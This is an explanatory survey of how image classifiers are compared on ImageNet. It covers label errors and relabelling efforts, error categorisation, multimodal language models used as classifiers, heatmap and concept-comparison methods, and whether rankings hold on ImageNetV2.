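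CLIP correctly classified 48 of the 50 "tobacco shop" images, and ResNet-50 correctly classified 25. The description that best fitted the images only CLIP got right was a sign hanging from a building. Choosing the classes with the widest gaps exaggerates such differences, and using CLIP to score the descriptions may favour patterns that CLIP models recognise easily.

Dunlap and colleagues also tested VisDiff's suggestion that ResNets do worse on images with people, using an object detector to find those images. On classes with similar numbers of images with and without people, ResNet-50 was 67.2% accurate on the images with people and 70.0% accurate on those without.

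## What the remaining ImageNet errors are

Some predictions count as mistakes only because the dataset's label is faulty. This is why much of the harm that cropping seemed to do to certain classes disappeared when Kirichenko and colleagues used revised labels.

The workers who checked ImageNet's photographs judged one class name at a time, without comparing it with the other 999. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows a feather boa labelled "quill", a school bus labelled "passenger car", and a pile of fruit and vegetables labelled only "zucchini".

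### Early corrections

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, showed every validation image that a network had misclassified to five Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, along with the predicted class. They asked whether that class was relevant to the image and counted the prediction as correct if at least four workers said yes.

| Network | Top-1 error, original labels | Top-1 error after human judgement |
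|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 31.39% | 17.93% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.53% | 14.37% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.85% | 10.87% |
| ResNet-101 | 22.69% | 9.47% |

The order of the four networks stayed the same, but the gaps between them changed. ResNet-101 led DenseNet-161 by 80 images on the original labels and by 700 after human judgement.

The corrected error rates are probably too low. The workers only saw predictions that differed from the label, so a network that repeated a wrong label was still counted as correct. "Relevant" is also a lenient standard, since the label "wing" is relevant to a photograph of an airliner.

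Two studies from 2020 gave each image a set of acceptable labels instead of one. Multi-label accuracy is the share of images for which a model's first choice is in that set. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) collected the first choices of 72 models on 20,000 validation images and about as many from ImageNetV2. Three trained annotators marked each of the 182,597 distinct predictions as correct or incorrect. They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the validation images.

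Beyer and colleagues checked the labels of the whole validation set. Six models proposed labels, and five crowd workers judged the proposals for the 24,889 images on which the models did not all agree with the original label. Beyer and colleagues dropped 3,163 images because no label survived. The resulting label set, ReaL, covers the other 46,837 images and is the one Kirichenko and colleagues used.

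### Five reviewers and 676 mistakes

By 2022 the best models had so few mistakes left on Shankar and colleagues' validation images that people could look at every one. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, did this for ViT-3B, a Vision Transformer with 3 billion parameters and 89.5% top-1 accuracy. Its multi-label accuracy was 96.3%, which left 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five, all authors of the paper, reviewed them in stages:

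1. None of the 72 earlier models had made 221 of these predictions, so nobody had judged them yet. Each reviewer judged all 221, the panel discussed every image on which it was not unanimous, and then it voted. It accepted the prediction or faulted the original label in 140 cases, leaving 536 mistakes.
2. The panel went through the 536 again, including those that the 2020 annotators had rejected. It cleared another 158 as correct, unclear or wrongly labelled.
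3. It graded each of the remaining 378 as major or minor and assigned it to one of four categories. (A flow chart in the paper gives 382.)

The reviewers defined each class by its validation images, which don't always match the dictionary definition. They also researched details in the images to check predictions. When the model labelled a yellow car as a taxi, for example, they recognised a bridge in the background, looked up taxis in that city, found the same car model and licence plate design, and accepted the prediction.

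A mistake is major if someone who understands the class definitions would find it obviously wrong, such as labeling a piece of dough "jigsaw puzzle". Calling a kuvasz a Great Pyrenees is a minor mistake, since both are large white dogs. The panel graded 155 mistakes as major, which is about 40% of the mistakes that survived the review, but only 23% of the original 676 and 0.8% of the 20,000 images. ViT-3B's top-1 error was 10.5%, so major mistakes make up only a small part of its measured error.

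| Category | Example | Share of the 378 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained: confusion of two similar classes | "sundial" for a wall clock | 64.0% |
| Fine-grained, with an object that has no ImageNet class | "hamster" for a chinchilla | 14.3% |
| Spurious correlation: the surroundings suggest an absent object | "desktop computer" for a desk with a screen and mouse but no computer | 13.8% |
| Non-prototypical: an unusual example of its class | "hamper" for an odd-looking stove | 7.9% |

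The errors were spread across many classes. The two most common confusions, one between two lizard classes and one between two lemur classes, occurred five times each, so better training images for a few classes would not help much.

The training labels are also unreliable. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation images with exact copies in the training set, and every copy had a different label from the matching validation image. When they removed the copies and retrained a ResNet-50, its accuracy on those 797 images rose from 26.9% to 40.2%, while its overall accuracy stayed at 76.0%.

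The panel then reviewed a second model, Greedy Soups, which averages the weights of several fine-tuned networks and has a top-1 accuracy of 90.9%. It made 341 mistakes on the labels as corrected for ViT-3B, but 198 of its predictions were new. The panel accepted 82 of these and judged 10 others problematic. This raised Greedy Soups' multi-label accuracy from 98.1% to 98.6%, compared with 97.9% for ViT-3B, and increased its lead from 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. Labels corrected for only one model favour that model, so a close comparison requires reviewing the predictions of both.

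On a subset of 1,000 images, ViT-3B scored 97.8%, Greedy Soups 98.6% and the best of five trained people 97.4%. ViT-3B's lead over that person is about four images, so they are effectively tied. The person was more accurate than both models on objects (99.0%) but less accurate on animals and other organisms (95.4%). Shankar and colleagues found a similar split in 2020. All five people missed ten of their 2,000 test images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models missed 27, mostly of objects. The labels for these images had been reviewed, so at least some of the images that every model gets wrong are not labelling errors.

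### ImageNet-M

ImageNet-M (for "major") is a test set of 68 images that a good classifier should label correctly. Vasudevan and colleagues started from ViT-3B's 155 major mistakes and ran three more models on those images: Greedy Soups, a network pretrained on Instagram photographs, and a zero-shot model trained partly on image and text pairs. They kept an image if at least three of the four models made a major mistake on it.

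ViT-3B scores 0 on the 68 images because of how they were selected. The Instagram model got 9 right, Greedy Soups 19 and the zero-shot model 24, although the zero-shot model had the lowest multi-label accuracy of the four. Among models not used to select the images, most from AlexNet to the ResNets got between 10 and 25 right. CoCa, an image and text model fine-tuned on ImageNet (91.0% top-1), got 42.

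AlexNet does about as well here as Greedy Soups because the images were chosen from those that strong models get wrong, so weaker models that fail on other images are at no special disadvantage. The set is also tiny, with a standard error of four images at a score of about half, so the difference between 24 and 19 means little.

Vasudevan and colleagues advise against treating ImageNet-M as a leaderboard. They argue that a model that gets 40 images right and makes only minor mistakes on the rest could be better for some uses than one that gets 55 right and makes only major mistakes. They want researchers to look at the individual mistakes, which is feasible with 68 images.

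### Sorting the errors of 962 models

A panel can't review hundreds of models, and two panels might disagree. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, replaced the panel with a program. It tests each top-1 error against a list of explanations, from the mildest to the most serious, and stops at the first that fits:

1. **Overlapping classes.** The prediction means the same as the label or includes it, such as "tusker" (any animal with tusks) for an African elephant.
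2. **Missing labels.** The prediction is among the labels that the human reviewers accepted. Predictions that pass either this test or the one for overlapping classes count as correct.
3. **Fine-grained.** The prediction and a correct label belong to the same group of similar classes. The researchers drew up 161 such groups by hand. "Cornet" for a French horn is an example.
4. **Object without an ImageNet class.** The program finds the ten training images closest to the photograph by CLIP's vectors. If one of them belongs to the same group as the prediction, the photograph probably shows something similar. CLIP then picks the best name from a list drawn from WordNet, and the error falls here if that name is not an ImageNet class.
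5. **Non-prototypical.** The image is on the list that Vasudevan and colleagues' panel compiled.
6. **Spurious correlation.** The prediction and a correct label form one of 1,019 pairs of classes that appear together repeatedly in ReaL's labels. An example is "ski" for a picture of a ski mask and a mountain, with no skis.

The program calls whatever is left a model failure, the most severe kind of error. Peychev and colleagues checked it against the panel's categories for ViT-3B:

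| Panel's category | Errors | Program chose the same category | Program left it as a model failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained | 242 | 192 | 25 |
| Object without an ImageNet class | 54 | 20 | 14 |
| Non-prototypical | 30 | 12 | 0 |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 7 | 23 |

The program is good at recognising fine-grained errors and poor at recognising spurious correlations. Its "model failures" don't reliably measure severity, since the panel had put 39 of the 62 in one of the two fine-grained categories. But fine-grained errors are not always minor. The panel put 36 of the 68 images in ImageNet-M, all plain mistakes, in the fine-grained category.

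The researchers ran the program on 962 models, including CNNs, transformers and other designs, with training sets from about a million images to billions. Fine-grained confusions explained up to 88% of the multi-label errors on organisms, compared with up to 50% of those on artefacts (man-made things). Spurious correlations explained up to 15% of the best models' errors on artefacts, though the table above is a reason for caution about this figure.

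More accurate models also made less severe errors. The share of errors that were model failures fell as accuracy rose, and for artefacts it fell about three times as fast above roughly 80% top-1 accuracy as below it. Vasudevan and colleagues had found no statistical evidence that stronger models fix major mistakes first, but they compared only two models, for which 40.7% and 35.7% of mistakes were major.

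Models of equal accuracy differed only modestly in the kinds of errors they made. Those pretrained on larger datasets had a smaller share of model failures and more fine-grained errors, perhaps because they recognise the general kind of object in harder photographs but still miss the exact class. Among recent models with at least 92% multi-label accuracy, the 28 CNNs and 79 transformers differed only slightly, and the number of parameters hardly mattered.

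Top-1 accuracy predicts the mix of error types well across very different models, which is good evidence for using it as a summary. But two models with a similar mix can still fail on different images. ViT-3B and Greedy Soups did not differ significantly in their error types, yet Greedy Soups was right on 209 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes.

### When noisy labels change the order of models

Bad labels shift most models' scores without changing their rank. Shankar and colleagues tested 72 models and found an almost perfectly linear relationship between top-1 accuracy and multi-label accuracy. The median model scored 8.9 points higher on the reviewed labels, and few models changed rank. The researchers still recommended multi-label accuracy and warned that the close relationship might not last.

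Beyer and colleagues found that gains in accuracy on the original ImageNet labels came with smaller gains on ReaL among more accurate models. Each extra point on the original labels came with 0.86 points on ReaL in the less accurate half of their models, compared with 0.51 in the more accurate half.

| | Original labels | ReaL |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A-Large | 82.60% | 87.56% |
| ResNeXt-101 32×8d, pretrained on Instagram | 82.65% | 88.19% |
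| BiT-L | 87.55% | 90.54% |
| Noisy Student | 88.38% | 90.55% |
| The original labels themselves | 100% | 90.02% |

Noisy Student beat BiT-L by 0.83 points, or 415 images, on the original labels, but by almost nothing on ReaL. A model that reproduced every original label would score only 90.02% on ReaL (last row), less than either of these two. The leads differ because, near that level, a model can gain top-1 accuracy by learning which of several correct labels ImageNet tends to use.

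The class "desktop computer" is an extreme case, because most of its images also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked at random among the correct labels would match the original label 29.9% of the time, whereas Noisy Student matched it 71.1% of the time.

Long training can have a similar effect. Beyer and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs and again for 900. Accuracy on the original labels was nearly the same (76.0% and 75.9%), but accuracy on ReaL fell from 82.5% to 81.6%. When they removed the training images whose labels looked wrong and trained the network to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, the 900-epoch network reached 78.5% on the original labels and 84.1% on ReaL.

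The original ranking is reliable for models far apart in accuracy and for most models below about 80%. Above 80%, a lead of one percentage point or less may come from the labels rather than from better classification.

### Multimodal language models as classifiers

A multimodal language model accepts images and text and answers in words. It has not had the final training on ImageNet's labels that a supervised classifier gets, so it has had less opportunity to learn their peculiarities. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) relabelled 31,250 validation images from 625 classes and tested five such models on them. They left out most wild animals because non-experts can't label them reliably.

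A supervised classifier always returns one of the 1,000 classes, while a language model can return anything. Its score therefore depends on how researchers ask the question and turn the answer into a class. Kisel and colleagues compared three methods. In the first, the prompt lists all 1,000 classes, and any answer not on the list counts as wrong. The second uses the same prompt but replaces an answer that isn't on the list with the class name closest in meaning. The third gives no list and matches a free answer to the closest class name. These are the accuracies on the original labels:

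| Model | List, exact answer | List, closest name | No list, closest name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% |

InternVL3.5 ranks second when models must answer with an exact entry from the list, but last when they answer without the list. LLaVA-OneVision gains 18.6 points without the list, largely because 26.8% of its answers with the list were not on it.

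Multiple-choice questions, a common format in tests of these models, inflate the scores. On a sample of 625 images, GPT-4o scored 99.6% with four options when the wrong ones were random, 90.7% when the wrong ones were classes that a strong supervised model tends to confuse with the right one, and 74.7% with the full list of classes. GPT-4o's accuracy also rose from 75.8% to 86.0% when each request contained ten images of the same class instead of a random mixture, because it tended to give the whole group one label.

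Correcting the labels raised the language models' accuracy most. With the better method for each model, GPT-4o rose from 76.4% to 82.4% and Qwen3-VL from 68.7% to 76.7%. EVA-02, a supervised ViT and the most accurate model in the study, fell from 90.1% to 90.0%. GPT-4o's gap to EVA-02 shrank from 13.7 points to 7.7, but all five language models still ranked below the eight other models.

The annotators replaced the original label with a single different one on 1,894 images. The order reversed on these images, with GPT-4o right on 38.3% and EVA-02 on 26.8%. Kisel and colleagues take this as a sign that supervised models have learned the original labelling habits.

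The new labels for these images are also unreliable. In a second pass, annotators saw GPT-4o's answer among several anonymous suggestions, and in about half of the disputed cases they adopted it or added it to their own labels. The annotation tool had also shown them a model's top 20 predictions from the start. Some of the language models' gain could therefore come from the influence of model predictions on the labels.

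Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, extended the work to all 50,000 validation images, using seven trained annotators and revised class definitions. They judged about 12% of the original labels wrong, including those of the 3.8% of images that show no ImageNet class, and gave 33.3% of images more than one label. Russakovsky and colleagues had found only five wrong labels in 1,500 test images. The revised class definitions probably explain some of the difference. In the "black-footed ferret" class, for example, nearly all the photographs show domestic ferrets.

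| Model | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| SigLIP 2 (giant) | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| SigLIP | 84.9% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.0% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 69.5% | 74.9% |

SigLIP 2, trained on images and captions, overtakes the supervised EfficientNetV2 on the new labels. The language models gain 5 or 6 points but stay far behind. The annotators' final check, which was still under way, used language models' predictions as suggestions, so the doubt about model-assisted labels applies to these labels too.

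Volkov and colleagues also drew a box around each object they labelled, which let them test the models on single objects. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole images to 58.0% on 96,051 tight crops, while Gemma 4's fell from 75.4% to 59.7%, so EVA-02 lost its 16-point lead. The supervised models, which were trained on whole images, may have lost the most accuracy because many of the crops are small and hard to recognise without their surroundings.

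## Comparing classifiers with heatmaps and learned concepts

EVA-02 lost 33 points of accuracy when Volkov and colleagues cropped the validation images tightly around single objects, which suggests that it relies partly on an object's surroundings. That test required people to draw a box around every object. Heatmaps, which are coloured overlays marking the parts of an image that contributed most to a classifier's answer, are a way to look for this kind of dependence without human labels.

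Xuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *VAC-CNN*, describe a visual tool of the same name for comparing up to 13 CNNs, including AlexNet, SqueezeNet, MobileNetV2 and several ResNets. They start from the premise that accuracy and computational complexity are not enough to understand how models behave, and they designed the tool for people with little experience of machine learning. A comparison goes through five displays:

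1. A scatter plot places each network by complexity and accuracy, much like Canziani and colleagues' chart.
2. A radar chart breaks the accuracy down into eight broad groups of classes, such as animals and fungi. Bar charts continue down to single classes.
3. A map shows the 1,000 classes as points, with classes that the network tends to confuse close together.
4. The user picks some networks, a class and a heatmap method, and the tool lists each network's heatmap next to its label and confidence.
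5. For a single image, a matrix gives the similarity between every pair of networks' heatmaps.

The tool builds the class map from the networks' confidences. Suppose crayfish photographs get an average confidence of 0.20 for "American lobster", and lobster photographs get 0.10 for "crayfish". The two distances are 1 − 0.20 and 1 − 0.10, and the tool uses their average, 0.85. Software then arranges the classes on a flat map so that those at short distances end up near each other. Most pairs are almost never confused and have a distance close to 1, so a small number of confusions determines the layout. Temperature scaling would change the distances.

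### How Grad-CAM makes a heatmap

The tool offers five heatmap methods. Its worked comparison of several networks uses Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps of a CNN's last convolutional layer. Each filter in that layer produces one map, a grid of values that is 14 by 14 in VGG-16.

1. Choose a class and calculate how much its score would change if each value in the feature maps rose slightly. This is the gradient.
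2. Average the gradients within each map to get one weight per map.
3. Multiply every map by its weight and add up the results.
4. Set negative values to zero and stretch the grid to the size of the image.

Suppose two maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.2. At a position where their values are 4 and 3, the weighted sum is 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4, and the heatmap is bright. Where their values are 1 and 5, the sum is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, and the heatmap is blank.

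Selvaraju and colleagues used heatmaps to find a possible explanation for a classifier's errors, then tested it by retraining. They had trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search, and it scored only 82% on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the training pictures 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images the same, accuracy on the test set rose to 90%.

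A heatmap is weak evidence without a follow-up test. Selvaraju and colleagues also covered patches of 2,510 images and measured how much the class score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.254 with Grad-CAM heatmaps and 0.168 with those from Guided Backpropagation, an older method. Grad-CAM did better, but a bright area is still a poor guide to how much covering it changes the score.

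### The crayfish example

Xuan and colleagues demonstrate their tool through an imagined user, Alice, a student of animal behaviour. She notices that the networks' accuracies vary widely on the class "crayfish", where AlexNet scores 14%, a small ShuffleNet 32%, SqueezeNet 36% and MobileNetV2 48%. She uses Grad-CAM to compare these four with three ResNets. Most of the crayfish photographs have cluttered backgrounds. On the photograph she opens, AlexNet's heatmap covers a very small region and ResNet-152's is among the largest. She finds the same pattern in more images and concludes that networks with smaller highlighted regions do badly on cluttered pictures.

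With 50 validation images per class, the four accuracies correspond to 7, 16, 18 and 24 correct images. The gap between AlexNet and MobileNetV2 is statistically significant. At most 31 images can have one model right and the other wrong, so the McNemar statistic is at least 17² / 31 = 9.3, above the threshold of 3.84. ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet differ by only two images, so their statistic is at most 2. Alice also picked this class out of 1,000 because the accuracies varied so much, and the widest gaps among many classes tend to be partly luck.

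The link between region size and accuracy is much less well supported than the accuracies themselves. Xuan and colleagues report no region sizes and no count of the images that fit the pattern. They show results for three of the seven networks on one photograph, and they describe the animal as a shrimp, in which case the photograph's label is wrong. AlexNet is also a much weaker network than a ResNet, so almost any other difference between the two will appear to correlate with accuracy.

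Part of the difference in region size may come from the heatmap method. The last feature maps of AlexNet and VGG-16 have about the same number of values, but a ResNet's are only 7 by 7. One bright value therefore covers about 2% of the image in a ResNet's heatmap and about 0.5% in AlexNet's, before the software smooths the edges.

Someone could test Alice's conclusion by changing the backgrounds and measuring the drop in accuracy, as Xiao and colleagues did. Her choice of a ResNet is still sensible, but she would have made the same choice from the class accuracies alone.

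In the paper's other example, a student examines how ResNet-152 classifies photographs of flamingos. The heatmap highlights the bird in every photograph, including one that the network labels "crane". A heatmap shows where the evidence is, so it can't explain a mistake when the location is right. Xuan and colleagues added a histogram of colours in the highlighted region for such cases, but they admit it often fails to explain anything.

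### Twelve novices

Xuan and colleagues tested the tool with 12 graduate students, who rated their own knowledge of CNNs at a median of 2.5 out of 10. Each had a five-minute tutorial and then spent about half an hour exploring the networks. They gave the tool a median rating of 8 out of 10 for ease of use and 6 for helpfulness. Three participants doubted that the colour histograms were convincing in some situations, and two made little use of the class map.

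Xuan and colleagues consider their design goals achieved, but the trial had no comparison group and no task with a right answer. It shows that novices could operate the tool, but not whether they chose better networks than they would have from a table of accuracies. The researchers acknowledge, among other limits, that judging differences between networks remains "largely observation-based" and that the tool can't summarise heatmaps over a whole dataset.

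### Heatmaps from randomised networks

A network's weights hold everything it has learned, so a heatmap that explains its decisions should change when the weights do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet with random numbers, block by block from the output end, and comparing the heatmaps with the originals at each stage. They also trained small networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

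Guided Backpropagation failed the test of randomizing a network's weights. It traces a class score back to the pixels and discards negative contributions on the way, which gives crisp outlines of objects, but these outlines hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies them by a Grad-CAM heatmap, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar images. Some other methods multiply the gradient by the input image. Their maps still looked like the bird in that image after several blocks of weights were randomized, because the image remained visible in them.

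Plain Grad-CAM passed, so the objection doesn't invalidate VAC-CNN's main example. But the result depends on how one measures change. On structural similarity, a standard measure of how alike two images look, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. VAC-CNN's matrix also offers structural similarity as an option, and choosing it could make two very different networks appear to agree.

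A heatmap method that passes a sanity check on one network may fail it on another. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that how much the heatmaps changed differed between models, and recommends testing each combination of model and method. VAC-CNN has 65 such combinations. As future work, Xuan and colleagues suggest using a test of this kind to recommend heatmap methods to users.

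These results also affect how to interpret an earlier experiment. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 people heatmaps from VGG-16 and AlexNet, using only images that both networks labelled correctly, and asked which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favour VGG-16, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation. VGG-16 was the more accurate network, but people preferred it even with Guided Backpropagation, whose heatmaps barely depend on the weights. They may have been responding to the architecture, since networks with different arrangements of layers produce different heatmaps even with random weights. Comparing two checkpoints of one architecture would avoid this problem.

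### Matching concepts between two networks

Heatmaps leave open what a network has recognised in the highlighted region. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compare networks by the visual patterns they have learned. Their method, RSVC, works on one class at a time:

1. Cut images that a network assigns to the class into 16 patches each, enlarge the patches and run them through the network. Record the values in its second-to-last layer.
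2. Break these values down into ten components. A component, together with the patches that show it most strongly, is a "concept", such as the tail of a blue jay.
3. Use the second network's values for the same patches to predict how strongly each patch shows the first network's concept. The prediction is a weighted sum, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
4. Calculate the correlation between predicted and actual strengths on new images. A value near 1 means that the second network holds the same information, and a value near 0 means that the method can't find it there.

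The researchers tested RSVC on two ResNet-18s trained to recognise birds. In one network's training images, a small pink square appeared on 70% of the common eiders, a kind of duck. In the other's, it appeared on half of all images, regardless of species. Both networks were about 34% accurate. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network that had a similarity of about 0 to the second, while two other eider concepts matched well. RSVC therefore detected a known difference in the cues the networks used, which their accuracies did not show.

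On ImageNet, Kondapaneni and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 with 79.8% accuracy and a small ViT with 81.3%. Most concepts in their comparisons had a similarity above 0.6, but a few that mattered a lot to one network's decisions had no good match in the other. For the class "barbell", the ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell. When the researchers predicted this concept from the ViT, the prediction was too high for patches with weight plates and too low for patches with people. For "strawberry", the ViT had a concept for mixed fruit that the ResNet-50 lacked. They caution that a network lacking a concept is not necessarily worse at the class.

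To check that such differences affect the output, they replaced a concept's strengths in one network with the values predicted from the other, then had that network classify the images again. The network's labels changed more often when the concept was important and the predicted values matched the original ones poorly. Replacing unimportant concepts had almost no effect on the class scores.

The number of unmatched concepts depends on the settings. A heavier penalty in step 3 lowers the similarities, and splitting the values into 20 concepts instead of ten produces disproportionately more poor matches. The breakdown in step 2 loses more information in some networks than in others. As a baseline, two copies of a ViT fine-tuned on birds with different random seeds had an average similarity of 0.89, while two ViTs of about the same accuracy that had been pretrained by different methods had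 0.80. The barbell and strawberry examples have no such baseline, and they are single cases picked because they are easy to interpret.

### What one network groups together

Extracting concepts from each network separately hides small differences between similar networks, because the two yield nearly the same concepts. *Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) shows this with a digit classifier at two stages of training, at 94% and 98% accuracy. An established method produced indistinguishable sets of example images for the two stages. The paper proposes RDX, which searches directly for images that one network places close together and the other does not.

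RDX represents each image by the vector a network computes for it. For every image it ranks all the others from nearest to farthest, separately in networks A and B. It then scores each pair of images:

difference = tanh(γ × (rank in A − rank in B) / smaller of the two ranks)

The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1, and γ sets how quickly it approaches those limits. For example, a pair with rank 500 in A and 600 in B differs by 100 places, as does a pair with rank 1 in A and 101 in B, but the fractions are −0.2 and −100. The formula therefore gives far more weight to the second pair, which are nearest neighbours in A and well apart in B. RDX then looks for groups of images with strongly negative differences and shows a sample of each group as a grid. Before the comparison, researchers can apply a linear transformation that brings one network's vectors as close as possible to the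 other's, which removes differences that such a transformation can account for.

The most informative comparison at nearly equal accuracy is between DINO and DINOv2, two ViTs trained on images without labels. Kondapaneni and colleagues used photographs of gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys, three ImageNet classes that models often confuse. A linear classifier was 91.8% accurate on DINO's vectors and 92.1% on DINOv2's. DINOv2 had separate groups for tan gibbons and for gibbons with white fur on the chin. DINO's own groups often followed the scene, such as apes behind fences, siamangs on grass, or distant animals among branches. The researchers suggest that DINO is more sensitive to the background, which could be tested by swapping backgrounds.

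The evidence that RDX works comes from deliberately altered networks, where it recovered the change more clearly than the older methods. It also did better than them on a score that counts how often two images in a grid are closer in one network than in the other, but that is exactly what RDX searches for. The differences it finds are only loosely linked to accuracy. In a comparison of an ordinary CLIP model with one fine-tuned on nature photographs, only the fine-tuned model grouped certain maple leaves by species, yet simple classifiers trained on either model's vectors did reasonably well on those leaves. The researchers acknowledge that connecting such differences to performance needs more work.

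### The fewest pixels that keep the answer

Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, measured how little of an image a classifier needs to give the same label. Their software ranks the pixels by importance by covering parts of the image, checking whether the label changes, and repeating this with ever smaller parts. It then starts from a blank image and adds pixels in order of importance until the classifier gives its original label. The resulting set of pixels is only approximately the smallest, because finding the true minimum would take far too much computation.

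They applied this to 15 models and 1,000 ImageNet images, of which 500 came from the validation set and so had public labels. The accuracies here are for those 500:

| Model | Accuracy | Average share of the image needed |
|---|---|---|
| ViT Large | 90.0% | 9.9% |
| EVA Giant | 89.4% | 5.4% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Huge (version 2) | 89.4% | 6.5% |
| ViT Huge (version 1) | 88.2% | 15.6% |
| ConvNeXt-V2 Large | 88.0% | 8.1% |
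| ResNet-152 (recipe A2) | 84.2% | 14.4% |
| Inception V4 | 84.0% | 23.0% |

ResNet-152 and Inception V4 differ by one in the number of images they classify correctly, but Inception V4 needs 1.6 times as much of the picture. ViT Huge and ConvNeXt-V2 Large also differ by one correct image, but the ViT needs almost twice as much of the picture as the ConvNeXt.

Of the 15 models, the nine with at least 87% accuracy needed 5% to 16% of the image, and the six below 85% needed 13% to 25%. Alice's conclusion from the crayfish suggested the opposite, but both findings can be true, because a network may use the whole crayfish when it is visible and still recognise one from a claw. Better classifiers therefore do not always need to see more of the image.

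Kelly and colleagues call the models with tiny sets "myopic" and suspect overfitting. A small set could equally be a strength, because a model that gives the same label when 95% of the image is blank is robust to damage unlike anything in ordinary photographs. Kelly and colleagues make this point about the Inception models, whose large sets may show that these models cope badly with blanked images.

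The sets also lie in different places. On images that the best model of each family got right, the overlap between EVA Giant and ConvNeXt-V2 Huge was 0.287, where 1 means identical sets and 0 means no shared pixels. Their sets are similar enough in size that the overlap could have reached about 0.9. However, one image can contain several separate sets, each enough for the label, and Kelly and colleagues compared only the highest-ranked set from each model. Rerunning the software on the same model with a different random seed would show how much of the disagreement comes from the search, but the study used only one seed.

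Models needed slightly more of the image for wrong answers than for right ones, by 2.6 percentage points after allowing for differences between models. Kelly and colleagues propose using the size of the set as a warning sign for mistakes. The effect is small for that purpose, particularly in the most accurate model, ViT Large, which needed an average of 9.8% of the image for right answers and 11.1% for wrong ones.

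## Whether ImageNet rankings hold on other data

Unless two classifiers are close in ImageNet accuracy, the more accurate one is almost always also better on new photographs of the same 1,000 classes. This is the strongest argument for ranking classifiers by ImageNet accuracy. The argument is much weaker for small, specialised datasets, especially among models that already do well on ImageNet.

### One validation set for tuning and reporting

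A score on held-out images is a fair estimate only if nobody used those images to make choices about the model. Thousands of papers have reported scores on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and many researchers also tune on them. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) gives examples from widely used code. The official PyTorch training example measures validation accuracy after every epoch and keeps the best checkpoint. The code for DeiT, BEiT and MAE, three methods for training ViTs, labels the validation score "test".

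Until 2025, people usually looked up the best score on Papers with Code, a public site that Coursera credits with 1,500 leaderboards. Meta, its owner, shut it down in July 2025. Its data remain public, but according to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), the leaderboards are gone and the address now leads to a Hugging Face page of trending papers. Niels Rogge of Hugging Face said in June 2026 that he was reviving the site, using AI agents to extract results from papers and checking them himself. The results table of timm, a library of pretrained image models, is a more direct record because it lists checkpoints instead of papers. The version Li used for the background experiments has 1,556 rows.

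### ImageNetV2

Recht and colleagues tested what all this reuse had done by building a second test set, ImageNetV2. They collected Flickr photographs from about the same period as the originals and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same task as before. They then picked ten photographs per class, 10,000 in all, and removed wrong labels by hand. Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models hardly changed:

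| Model | Original top-1 | ImageNetV2 top-1 | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-5-Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A-Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (a method older than deep CNNs) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

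The fall in accuracy is too large to be due to chance, because the margin of error on 10,000 images is at most one percentage point. Either the new images are harder, or researchers had overfitted to the old ones by keeping whatever happened to work on them.

The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new images, although overfitting should hurt them most, since they build on years of tuning against the old ones. Accuracy on the new images is about 1.11 times accuracy on the old ones minus 20.2 points, so a model at 60% drops to 46.4% and one at 80% drops to 68.6%. A 20-point lead on the old images becomes a 22-point lead on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that overfitting is an unlikely cause of the drop, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out a form that inflates every model's score by the same amount.

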